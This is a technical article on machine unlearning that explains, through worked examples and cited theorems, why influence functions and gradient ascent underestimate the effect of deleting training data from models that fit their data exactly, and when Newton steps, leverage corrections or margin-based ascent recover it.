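These experiments all change labels rather than delete examples. They show that influence is a poor substitute for sensitivity to labels, which it was not designed to measure. Geertsema and Geertsema say that influence still correctly measures sensitivity to small changes in an example's weight. Its failure at deletion therefore needs a separate explanation.

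### Why a correct slope gives the wrong answer

At interpolation, small changes in an example's weight have no effect. If a model fits every example, its loss is zero and stays zero when the examples are reweighted. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) credits Wen, Yu and Greiner with an early version of this point, that parameters that reduce a convex loss to zero also minimise the reweighted loss.

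That leaves open which of the many minimisers training would reach under the new weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) answers this for overparameterised linear models with squared loss and linearly independent inputs. It proves that gradient descent from the same starting point, with sufficiently small steps, reaches the same interpolator for any positive weights. Reweighting changes only how much each training input contributes to a step, and only one combination of the inputs leads from the starting point to an exact fit.

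Zhai and colleagues were studying a different problem from unlearning, namely why giving more weight to under-represented groups often fails to help large models. To illustrate the theorem, they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training and two methods that reweighted the examples all converged to the same parameters. They also extended the result to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss. As the width grows, the difference between the weighted and unweighted models' predictions shrinks to zero.

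The theorem explains what happens to the two-point model as the weight w on x₂ falls from 1 to 0. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives

- (1, 2, 0) for w = 1
- (1, 2, 0) for w = 0.5
- (1, 2, 0) for w = 0.01
- (1, 0, 0) for w = 0.

The parameters stay constant for every positive weight and jump when the weight reaches zero. The influence function correctly gives a slope of zero at w = 1, but extrapolating from there to w = 0 misses the jump. In the one-parameter model, the path was a smooth curve, (1 + 3w)/(1 + w), so linear extrapolation at least moved the parameter in the right direction. Here all the higher derivatives at w = 1 are also zero, so including them would not help.

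The jump depends on training until convergence. A small weight makes the loss nearly flat in the direction that only x₂ determines, so gradient descent takes longer to converge in that direction. With the same small step size, the final stage of convergence is almost 40 times slower at w = 0.01 than at w = 1. If training stops early, the model with the small weight is still closer to the retrained one, and its parameters vary smoothly with w. But then it does not interpolate the training data, and its loss gradients are not zero.

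### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to a single update, computed at the original parameters of a model that fits its training data exactly. Repeating a noiseless update does not help, because the second step starts from the same parameters as the first. If noise or an imperfect fit moves the model away from interpolation, later steps have nonzero gradients, and repeated ascent can change the model a great deal. The theorem also does not cover gradients computed at earlier checkpoints, where examples the model has not yet fit still have nonzero residuals.

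For these updates to become zero, the loss must be differentiable at an exact fit. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error, |y − f(θ, x)|, does not. Its gradient stays as large as the output gradient however small the residual becomes, and is undefined when the residual is zero. The loss on each example must also be lowest at an exact fit, which excludes methods that count a ridge penalty as part of that loss. Sun and Valaee (2026) use such a method in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*. Their forget-set gradient includes a share of the penalty's gradient, so it can be nonzero even when every residual on the forget set is zero.

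When a model only comes close to interpolation, the chain rule still limits the size of the update. An example with residual r contributes at most the product of |r|, the length of its output gradient, and the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If training on the two-point data stops when the residual of x₂ is 0.001, one step of gradient ascent with η = 1 moves the parameters by about 0.0014, while retraining would move them by about 2.

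A step size of about 1,400 would cover that distance, but in the wrong direction. The step is parallel to x₂ = (1, 1, 0), so it changes the first parameter as much as the second and makes the prediction for x₁ wrong. The sign of the residual determines whether the step raises or lowers the parameters. If training had stopped with the prediction for x₂ at 3.001 instead of 2.999, the same step size would push the prediction further above 3, whereas retraining would lower it to 1. Close to interpolation, this sign may depend on little more than when training stopped.

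This bound on the update assumes that the matrix's operator norm stays below a fixed value, but the norm of an inverse Hessian can grow without limit as a ridge penalty shrinks toward zero.

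## Can the inverse of the curvature make up for a vanishing gradient?

In linear regression, the inverse of the curvature can make up for a vanishing gradient, but only if the curvature is computed without the example being deleted. As a ridge penalty shrinks towards zero, the deleted example's loss gradient shrinks in proportion, while the inverse Hessian of the retain set grows at the same rate in the direction that only this example determined. The Newton step multiplies the two and reaches the retrained model. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full training set, in which the deleted example still supplies curvature in that direction, so the inverse doesn't grow to offset the shrinking gradient.

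### Without a penalty, zero stays zero

At exact interpolation, an overparameterised linear model has a singular (non-invertible) Hessian. In the two-point example the Hessian is x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ, and its last row and column are zero because neither input uses the third coordinate. The usual substitute for the inverse is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the Hessian along directions with curvature and maps the flat directions to zero. But the vanishing theorem of Block and colleagues covers every such matrix, so the update is still zero.

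### Letting a ridge penalty shrink

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, y the list of labels, and K = XXᵀ the matrix of inner products between inputs. Ridge regression minimises

½‖y − Xθ‖² + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

(The penalty here stays the same when an example is deleted, whereas Guo and colleagues reduce it in proportion. The difference disappears as λ approaches zero.) The minimiser is θ* = Xᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, so the residuals are

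r = y − K(K + λI)⁻¹y = λ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

a formula that *Ridge Regularization* (2020) derives in its treatment of cross-validation. If the inputs are linearly independent, K has an inverse and (K + λI)⁻¹y approaches the finite vector K⁻¹y. For small λ, the residuals are therefore proportional to λ.

The loss gradient of example i is −rᵢxᵢ, so the influence function moves the parameters by

−rᵢH⁻¹xᵢ, where H = XᵀX + λI.

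As λ shrinks, H⁻¹ grows without limit, but only in directions orthogonal to every training input. Since xᵢ has no component in those directions, H⁻¹xᵢ approaches a finite vector, and the influence step shrinks to zero along with the residual.

The Newton step replaces H with the retain-set Hessian, H_R = H − xᵢxᵢᵀ. The two steps differ by a factor that depends on the example's leverage,

hᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

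Leverage is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that comes from the example itself. It is also how far the model's prediction for xᵢ rises if its label rises by 1. Multiplying H⁻¹xᵢ by the retain-set Hessian gives

H_R H⁻¹xᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ(xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ) = (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ,

and therefore

H_R⁻¹xᵢ = H⁻¹xᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

So the Newton step is the influence step divided by one minus the leverage. Geertsema and Geertsema point to the same correction in Cook and Weisberg's 1982 formula for deleting a point from a regression.

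A model that interpolates follows each label exactly, so its leverages are all 1. With a ridge penalty they fall slightly short:

1 − hᵢ = λ[(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

This is proportional to λ when λ is small, just as the residual is. Dividing one by the other cancels λ:

rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ) = [(K + λI)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

The ratio is the error the model would make on example i if it had been trained without that example. Statisticians use it to do leave-one-out cross-validation without retraining. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) extends the shortcut to the minimum-norm interpolator, where the residual and one minus the leverage are both zero but their ratio still has a finite limit. For x₂ in the two-point example, the limit is 2, because its label is 3 and the model retrained without it predicts 1.

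The Newton step is exact for least squares at every positive λ. As λ approaches zero, the ridge model retrained on R approaches the minimum-norm interpolator of R, so the model produced by the Newton step does too. Setting λ to zero before calculating the step leaves the model unchanged.

### The two-point example with a penalty

These are the results of deleting x₂ at two values of λ:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
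|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 1, 0) | (1.010, 1.971, 0) |
| Residual of x₂ | 1 | 0.0197 |
| One minus the leverage of x₂ | 0.4 | 0.0098 |
| Influence function's estimate | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (1.009, 1.951, 0) |
| Newton step's estimate | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.990, 0, 0) |
| Retrained model | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.990, 0, 0) |

The influence function gives 40% of the required change at λ = 1 and about 1% at λ = 0.01. In both cases, this fraction equals one minus the leverage.

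The Newton step can recover the full change because the penalty determines the size of the small residual. The penalty pulls the second coordinate towards zero with a force of λ times its value, here 0.01 × 1.971 = 0.01971. Only x₂ pulls the other way, so at the minimum its residual must equal that force. Once x₂ is removed, the only curvature in this direction is λ, which comes from the penalty. The Newton step therefore divides 0.01971 by 0.01, which gives 1.971, the amount to subtract.

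This makes the calculation sensitive to small errors when λ is tiny. At λ = 0.000001, the residual of x₂ is about 0.000002. An error of half that size, which could arise if training stopped slightly early, changes the estimated second coordinate by about 1.

A developer with access to the retain set could avoid this sensitivity by computing the retain-set gradient directly, including the penalty's share. But for least squares, a Newton step computed this way reaches the same answer from any starting parameters, including zero. It is a form of retraining, because it solves the regression on R from scratch and doesn't need the original model.

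### Following the weight down to zero

If λ stays at 0.01 and the weight w on x₂ falls from 1 to 0, the parameters move in a straight line from the original model to the retrained one, but at a very uneven rate. This is why the influence function predicts so little of the change.

| Weight on x₂ | Second coordinate | Share of the movement completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.971 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.952 | 1% |
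| 0.1 | 1.811 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 49% |
| 0.001 | 0.183 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Halving the weight w of x₂ barely changes the model because x₂ still far outweighs the penalty. In the second coordinate, x₂ contributes curvature w and the penalty contributes λ, so the model keeps fitting x₂ closely until w is about as small as λ. With λ = 0.000001, the effect of x₂ would be halved only at a weight of about one millionth.

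As λ approaches zero, this path turns into the jump that gradient descent produces without a penalty. The derivative at w = 1 is correct for every λ, but extrapolating from it misses more of the change as λ shrinks.

Adding higher derivatives helps slowly. If h is the leverage at w = 1, the share of the movement completed at weight w is

(1 − w)(1 − h) / (1 − (1 − w)h).

At w = 0, expanding this around w = 1 gives the series

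(1 − h)(1 + h + h² + h³ + …).

The influence function is the first term of a series, each further derivative adds another term, and the Newton step equals the whole sum. At λ = 1, the leverage is 0.6 and the first three terms cover 78% of the change. At λ = 0.01, it takes 234 terms to cover 90%. The number of terms needed to cover a given share of the change grows without limit as the model approaches interpolation.

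### Rescaled influence functions

The Newton step has a practical drawback, since each new forget set requires inverting a new Hessian. The *rescaled influence function* of Rubinstein and Hopkins avoids this by calculating a Newton step for each example separately and adding the results:

θ* + Σ H₋ᵢ⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*; zᵢ), summed over the forget set,

where H₋ᵢ is the Hessian without example i. For linear and logistic regression, each term is the ordinary influence divided by 1 − hᵢ, so one inverse Hessian is enough for every possible forget set. In logistic regression the leverage is

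hᵢ = p(1 − p) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ,

where p is the predicted probability. Because the estimates add up, someone looking for the 100 examples with the largest combined effect can simply pick the 100 with the largest individual scores.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regressions with a mild ridge penalty. Without the penalty, some of these models would have no finite minimiser. The model for the Enron spam dataset used word counts as features, and all the others used features from pretrained networks.

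| Dataset | Task | Parameters | Training examples | Parameters per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |
| CatDog | Cat or dog | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Car or truck | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Enron | Spam or genuine email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| DogFish | Dog or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |

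The last column helps predict where ordinary influence functions will struggle. In these models the leverages add up to no more than the number of parameters, so their average can't exceed the number of parameters per example. On IMDB the average is at most about 0.01, and the correction hardly matters. On DogFish this limit is at least 1, so it adds no information, because a leverage is never above 1 anyway.

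On every dataset except IMDB, which they kept for a separate test, they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set and retrained the model to find the true effect. The removed sets were random examples, clusters of similar examples, or examples with high estimated influence. The rescaled estimates were close to the true effects and to the Newton step in nearly every case, with some visible errors on ESC-50. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects and, on CatDog, ranked some sets in the wrong order, which can happen when leverage differs between examples.

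When Rubinstein and Hopkins trained on smaller and smaller samples of IMDB, the ordinary estimates became less accurate, while the rescaled ones stayed much closer to the true values. They also varied the penalty on DogFish and found that ordinary influence functions were accurate only when it was strong. Both results fit the algebra, because leverage rises with fewer examples and falls with a larger penalty.

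Rubinstein and Hopkins also simulated a simple poisoning attack, in which an attacker adds a particular test image to the training set with the wrong label so that the model will misclassify it. Using images of cars and trucks, they estimated how removing the planted image would change the model's output for it. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were too small. Influence functions can easily miss a poisoned example with high leverage, because the model fits its wrong label so well that little residual remains. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not claim that rescaling is a secure general defence.

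### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem behind rescaled influence functions bounds their distance from the Newton step. It requires every leverage to be at most 1 − 1/C for some constant C, and the bound gets worse as C grows. In the two-point example, C must be at least 2.5 when λ = 1 and at least 102 when λ = 0.01. At exact interpolation, no finite C is large enough. For linear regression on random Gaussian data without a penalty, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate C at about n/(n − d), for n examples and d parameters. This is 2 when n = 2d and grows without limit as n approaches d.

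The theorem also requires that different examples contribute curvature in mostly different directions. To see why, suppose the training set contains x₂ twice, with λ = 0.01, and we want to delete both copies. Deleting either copy alone changes the second coordinate by only about 0.01, because the other copy keeps it near its original value. The rescaled estimate adds these two changes to get about 0.02, but the correct change is 1.98. A Newton step that removes both copies from the Hessian together is exact. The same problem could arise when deleting a document with many near-copies, even though no single copy has high leverage.

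Newer theory explains the Newton step's advantage in ordinary conditions but barely covers interpolation. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) observe that earlier error bounds grow with the inverse cube of the penalty λ, which makes them very weak at the small penalties used in practice. Their new analysis needs the loss to be well curved only near the point where the Newton step lands.

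For logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, the same paper shows that after one random deletion the Newton step's error is of order d/n². The gap between the influence function and the Newton step is of order d^(3/2)/n², which is larger by a factor of √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters, that factor is about 10, but the result assumes that d is much smaller than √n, so such a model would need far more than 10,000 examples. The paper also proposes multiplying the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k) when deleting k random examples, because the deletion scales the Hessian by roughly (n − k)/n.

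### Small penalties in neural networks

Sun and Valaee use the retain-set Hessian after linearising the network, which means replacing it with a linear function of its parameters near the starting point. Their method describes the trained model by one coefficient for each training example and output. Each coefficient is the negative of the loss gradient with respect to that output, divided by λ. In the two-point example with λ = 0.01, the original model is −0.961x₁ + 1.971x₂, where 1.971 is the residual of x₂ divided by λ. Deleting x₂ must bring its coefficient to zero, so only the coefficient of x₁ needs calculating.

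On two linearised image classifiers, this method came close to the retrained parameters after deleting between 10% and 90% of the training data, or of one class. It worked less well on an ordinary network with two hidden layers. Sun and Valaee trained this network on 10,000 images of the digits 3 and 8, with a penalty, weighted by λ, on the distance from its starting parameters. The smaller they made λ, the less closely the unlearned network matched the retrained one, because a weaker penalty lets the parameters move further during training and the linear approximation becomes less accurate. A strong penalty kept the approximation accurate but made the network less accurate on new images.

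The cancellation of λ therefore does not carry over directly to deep networks. In linear regression, the Newton step is exact however small λ is, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the step along a nearly flat direction is long, and the curvature measured at the start of the step may not describe the loss at its end.

### Damping holds the model in place

Developers who apply influence functions to deep networks usually add damping to the Hessian. Unlike a ridge penalty, damping is not used in training, so it does not leave a residual that would make the Newton step nonzero.

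Damping can undo the Newton step's advantage even when there is a ridge penalty. In the two-point example with λ = 0.01, adding damping of c to the retain-set Hessian raises the curvature in the second coordinate from λ to λ + c. The step then covers a fraction λ/(λ + c) of the required change in that coordinate:

- 91% for c = 0.001
- 50% for c = 0.01
- 1% for c = 1.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping, which adds c times the identity to the Hessian, is equivalent to adding a penalty of (c/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the objective for moving the parameters θ away from their current values θ*. A damped influence function therefore estimates the effect of reducing an example's weight while also keeping the parameters near those values.

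### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

Basu and colleagues had reported in 2020 that influence functions often mispredict the results of retraining neural networks, and had called them fragile. Bae and colleagues split the discrepancy into five parts:

- **Warm start.** Influence functions describe changes near the current parameters, whereas retraining starts again from the beginning.
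- **Proximity.** Damping discourages movement away from the current parameters.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nothing is deleted.
- **Linearisation.** The estimate follows a straight line.
- **Solver error.** Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

In the unpenalised two-point example, the warm start accounts for the entire discrepancy, because further training on x₁ leaves the model at (1, 2, 0).

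Across tasks that included regression, image classification and language modelling, Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts were the largest in neural networks. They concluded that influence functions were accurately estimating something other than retraining, which they named the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For squared error, it is the θ that minimises

½ Σ (f(θ, x) − f(θ*, x))² − ½(y_z − f(θ, x_z))² + (c/2)‖θ − θ*‖²,

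where the sum runs over all the training examples and z is the one to delete. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to its current ones, the second rewards a worse fit to z, and the third is the effect of damping.

To test this, they trained several networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits and, for each network, deleted 20 random training examples one at a time. The table shows how well the change in test loss that influence functions predicted correlated with the changes under retraining and under the PBRF.

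| Network | Retrained from the original starting point | Retrained from the current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions agree closely with the PBRF, but this does little for unlearning, because their correlations with retraining are weak or even negative. At exact interpolation, the PBRF leaves the parameters unchanged. The current prediction f(θ*, x_z) equals the label y_z, so the second term cancels z's share of the first. The remainder is zero at θ* and positive everywhere else, so θ* is the minimiser whichever example is deleted. An influence function that returns zero therefore estimates the PBRF exactly, even though it unlearns nothing.

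Adjusting the damping does not resolve this, because more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Stronger weight decay, a ridge penalty applied during training, reduced the overall discrepancy, as it does in linear regression. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still useful for tasks that do not depend on exact retraining, such as finding mislabelled examples.

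### What later work has changed

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) questions the PBRF as a standard, noting that its objective was chosen to be close to influence functions, so the two agree partly by design. It instead compares methods with the effect of training the final model further. At exact interpolation, further training is no better a guide to unlearning, because a model that already fits the retain set has zero loss gradient on it.

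Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that deleting one example from a large dataset usually changes a network less than a different random seed does, so a low correlation with retraining over a few runs may reflect noise rather than a bad estimate. They propose predicting how a deletion changes the whole distribution of trained models, and found that existing methods could approximate this even for single examples. Noise may also explain some of the low correlations in the table, but it can't explain the two-point example, where training is deterministic.

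A third development uses the history of training instead of the Hessian at the final parameters. *Unrolled differentiation* follows each update to calculate how a small change in an example's weight would have changed the final parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) argues that influence functions cannot account for when the model saw an example or for the optimiser's bias towards some solutions over others that fit equally well. Unrolling does not require training to have converged, an advantage that *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also notes. If training stops while x₂ still has a sizeable residual, the earlier updates contain information about x₂.

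That advantage fades as training continues. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function computed with a pseudo-inverse, plus a component in the flat directions of the Hessian. This flat component depends on the path that training took and may never converge. In their regression experiment on the strength of concrete, the flat component had little effect on predictions. The two methods' estimates reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

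For linear models, the flat component is zero throughout. So once such a model interpolates its data, unrolled differentiation and the pseudo-inverse both give a change of zero.

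## Does the failure persist with classification losses, whose gradients never reach zero?

The failure persists in a weaker form. Most classifiers train with the logistic loss or its many-class version, cross-entropy. Both approach zero only as the parameters grow without limit, so the loss gradient of a well-fitted example is tiny but never zero. Influence functions and ascent steps of ordinary size therefore change the model, but by much less than retraining would. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that a single larger, suitably scaled ascent step brings a classifier close to what retraining could produce, provided that the training inputs are almost perpendicular to each other.

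### A loss that only approaches zero

The vanishing theorem of Block and colleagues does not cover the logistic loss, which has no lowest point. Take a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and let f(θ, x) be its raw score for an input. An example's margin is

q = y f(θ, x),

which is positive if the classifier gets the example right. The logistic loss, and the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, are

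ℓ = log(1 + e^(−q)) and p = 1/(1 + e^(−q)).

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), and its second derivative is p(1 − p). So 1 − p takes the place of the residual. It shrinks as the margin grows but is positive for every finite margin.

Suppose a linear classifier assigns probability 0.999 to the label of an input x of length 1, and every other training input is perpendicular to x. The margin on x is log 999, or about 6.9. A model retrained from zero weights without this example would learn nothing in the direction of x, so its margin on x would be 0 and its probability 0.5. Unlearning should therefore lower the margin by about 6.9.

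The influence function divides the gradient factor, 0.001, by the curvature, which is also about 0.001. This lowers the margin by about 1, which reduces the probability only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Damping of 0.01 raises the denominator to about 0.011, so the margin falls by only 0.09. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and gives the step size that gradient ascent would need to remove the whole margin.

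| Probability of the correct label | Margin to remove | Removed by influence function | Removed with damping of 0.01 | Ascent step size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 460 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 6,900 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 13.8 million |

Without damping, the update never shrinks to zero, because the curvature falls as fast as the gradient. (Under squared loss, the curvature stays constant while the gradient vanishes.) But the update covers a shrinking share of the required distance, because its size stays near 1 while the margin keeps growing. With damping, the update shrinks to zero.

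Rounding can turn a tiny gradient into an exact zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability p of the correct label rounds to 1 at a margin of about 17. Software that computes the slope as p − 1 then gets zero, so the update is also zero, as it is under squared loss.

With a ridge penalty, the Newton step again recovers the full change. For the penalty to stop training at a margin of 6.9, λ must be 0.001/6.9, or about 0.000145. After the example is removed, the only curvature in its direction is λ, so the Newton step is 0.001/λ, or 6.9. The example's leverage is 0.87, so the influence function recovers 13% of the change. At probability 0.999999, it would still recover 7%. Leverage approaches 1 much more slowly here than under squared loss, so the correction for leverage is less sensitive to small errors.

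### What training converges to

If no finite parameters minimise the loss, "the model that training produces" needs another definition. The length of the parameter vector keeps growing, but its direction settles down. Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2018. Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Once the training loss is low enough, continuous-time gradient descent converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem:

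minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The solution is the shortest parameter vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The problem is called margin maximisation because this vector, rescaled to length 1, also makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The solution is the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator.

A stationary point of this problem satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Every example has a margin of at least 1, and there are coefficients αᵢ ≥ 0 such that

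θ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ, xᵢ), with αᵢ = 0 unless the margin of example i is exactly 1.

The trained parameters are therefore a weighted sum of the examples' output gradients, which for a linear model are the inputs. Only examples exactly on the margin can contribute, and those that do are called support vectors.

For a linear classifier, exactly one vector meets the conditions, but for a network several may, and training can converge to one that is not the best solution.

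After a finite amount of training, the conditions hold approximately. Melamed and colleagues call θ an (ε, δ)-approximate KKT point if the weighted sum is within distance ε of θ and each example's coefficient times its excess margin is at most δ. (These are not the ε and δ of (ε, δ)-unlearning.) Both errors go to zero as training continues.

### Subtracting an example in one step

If the trained parameters are a sum with one term per example, an obvious way to delete an example is to subtract its term. Gradient ascent can do this, because the loss gradient of the forgotten example z is a multiple of the same output gradient:

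∇ℓ = −(1 − p) y ∇f(θ, x).

An ascent step of size β adds β∇ℓ to the parameters. Melamed and colleagues choose

β = α / (1 − p),

where α is the coefficient of z. The small factor 1 − p cancels, and the step produces

θ − α y ∇f(θ, x),

which is the sum over the retained examples alone. For other losses, the step size is α divided by the size of the loss's slope at the current margin.

In the example with probability 0.999, α is 6.9 and 1 − p is 0.001, which gives the step size of 6,900 in the table. Melamed and colleagues avoid such large steps by stating their theorems for parameters rescaled so that the margins are about 1. Rescaling a homogeneous classifier changes its probabilities but not which class it picks. At a margin of 1, p is 0.73, so the gradient is no longer tiny and the required step is only 3.7.

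The vanishing theorem does not rule out gradient-based unlearning with logistic loss, because the gradient is nonzero whenever the model's weights are finite. However, the step size needed grows without limit as training continues. With a fixed step size and no rescaling, the update goes to zero.

Under logistic loss, the factor 1 − p in the gradient is also always positive, so a small ascent step always lowers the margin of the forgotten example, whereas a tiny residual under squared loss can have either sign.

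### What the theorems guarantee

After the subtraction, the stationarity condition holds for the retain set, at least for a linear model. The retained examples must also keep margins of about 1. In such a model, the subtraction changes the margin of a retained example xₜ by at most α|x·xₜ|. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, this inner product is close to zero, so the retained margins barely change.

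Melamed and colleagues judge an unlearning method by the direction of the parameter vector it produces. They call a method (ε, δ, τ)-successful if, whichever training example it deletes, the resulting vector has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − τ with some (ε, δ)-approximate KKT point for the retain set. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Retraining meets this standard with τ = 0 and ε and δ as small as desired.

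Their theorems start from an (ε₁, δ₁)-approximate KKT point for m examples. The squared length of each input must be between 0.9 and 1.1, and the parameter ε_d limits how much two inputs may overlap.

| | Linear classifier | Two-layer ReLU network with n neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Largest inner product allowed | ε_d/(4m), with ε_d < 0.1 | ε_d/(4mn), with ε_d ≤ 0.01 |
| ε after the step | ε₁ + ε₁ε_d/(m − ε_d) | ε₁ + 9ε₁ε_d/(m − 9ε_d) + 23ε_d/√m |
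| δ after the step | δ₁ + δ₁ε_d/(m − ε_d) + 7.2ε_d/m | δ₁ + 9δ₁ε_d/(m − 9ε_d) + 22.6ε_d/m |
| τ | 0 | 82ε_d/m |

For the linear classifier, the cosine similarity between the result and the exact maximum-margin solution on the retain set is at least 1 − C(√ε_d + √ε₁ + √δ₁), for some constant C.

The network is harder to analyse because a ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so a small change in the parameters can switch neurons on or off and abruptly change the output gradients. The proof adds a small correction to each neuron's weights so that the neuron stays on or off for the same retained examples as before. Melamed and colleagues show that the corrected network nearly satisfies the KKT conditions, and that the parameters that the ascent step actually produces point in almost the same direction. Their analysis covers networks in which only the first layer is trained.

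A model can have a high cosine similarity to the retrained one without any unlearning. With m perpendicular inputs of length 1, the similarity between the original linear classifier and the retrained one is √((m − 1)/m), which is 0.949 for 10 examples and 0.9995 for 1,000. Doing nothing therefore achieves a τ of about 1/(2m). Melamed and colleagues prove that the original model generally fails their standard when τ is smaller than a constant divided by m, up to terms for overlap and incomplete training. But their bound on the similarity to the exact maximum-margin solution does not shrink with m, so it distinguishes gradient ascent from doing nothing only if √ε_d is well below 1/m.

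The guarantee with τ = 0 is more informative. In the perpendicular case, the original parameters are at distance 1 from the nearest weighted sum of retained inputs, which is the length of the missing term. After the ascent step, the distance is about ε₁, which goes to zero with more training.

Even a network that scores perfectly on this standard might not match a retrained one, because the standard only requires closeness to some KKT point of the retain set, and there may be many. Melamed and colleagues present this standard as a necessary condition for successful unlearning, and list its connection to privacy attacks as an open problem.

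The paper extends both theorems to several deletions by adding up separately scaled gradients, one for each forgotten example. It also shows that unlearning need not hurt accuracy on new data. If the inputs come from two opposite Gaussian clusters in enough dimensions, both the original and the unlearned network classify new points correctly with high probability. Each training example pushes the network's output on new points from its own cluster towards the right label, so removing one example does little harm.

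Their experiment trained networks with 400 neurons on 10 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions. They varied the step from 0 to 1.5 times the prescribed size, and the stationarity error was larger when the step was far from that size. For a network this size, the theorem requires inner products below about 0.0000006, but two such random inputs typically have an inner product of about 0.03. The method can evidently work far outside the conditions of the proof, although ten random inputs are an easy case.

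### When the examples overlap

The two-point regression example shows how subtraction fails when the inputs are not perpendicular. The minimum-norm interpolator is also a weighted sum of inputs:

(1, 2, 0) = −1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 1, 0).

Subtracting the term for x₂ leaves (−1, 0, 0), but retraining gives (1, 0, 0). The unlearned model would predict −1 for x₁, whose label is 1. (Under squared loss, someone would have to supply the coefficient 2, since the loss gradient is zero.)

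The subtraction fails because the coefficient of x₁ depends on x₂. The term for x₂ adds 2 to the first coordinate, so x₁ has a coefficient of −1 to bring the total back to 1. Without x₂, the coefficient of x₁ should be 1. If x₂ had been (0, 1, 0), the coefficients would have been 1 and 3, and subtracting the second term would have given exactly the right answer.

The failure also occurs in classification. Suppose a linear classifier trains on (1, 0) and (1, 1), both with label +1. The maximum-margin solution is (1, 0), which gives both examples a margin of 1. As a weighted sum of the examples, this solution has coefficient 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Deleting the first example by subtraction therefore leaves (0, 0), which cannot classify anything, whereas retraining gives (0.5, 0.5). The retained example has to become a support vector, but subtraction leaves its coefficient at zero.

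No other rule that uses only the model and the deleted example could reliably do better. If the retained example had been (1, −1), training would still have produced (1, 0), but retraining after the deletion would give (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (0.5, 0.5). Radić and colleagues prove that, for maximum-margin linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, two such retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no useful rule of this kind can meet a fixed unlearning guarantee for every dataset.

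This ambiguity disappears when the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Melamed and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, each coefficient is then close to 1 divided by the squared length of its input, whatever the other examples are. A developer can therefore work out the step size from the forgotten example alone. When inputs overlap, the developer generally needs the rest of the training data to find the coefficient.

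Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, offer a way to measure the overlap that matters. For linear regression with a ridge penalty, they compute

x_tᵀ H_R⁻¹ x_f

for a forgotten input x_f and any other input x_t. When x_t is a retained input they call this "retain cross-leverage", and when it is the forgotten input itself, "forget self-leverage". (Unlike ordinary leverage, it can exceed 1, because it uses the retain-set Hessian.) Multiplied by the forgotten example's residual, it gives the size of the change that retraining makes to the prediction for x_t.

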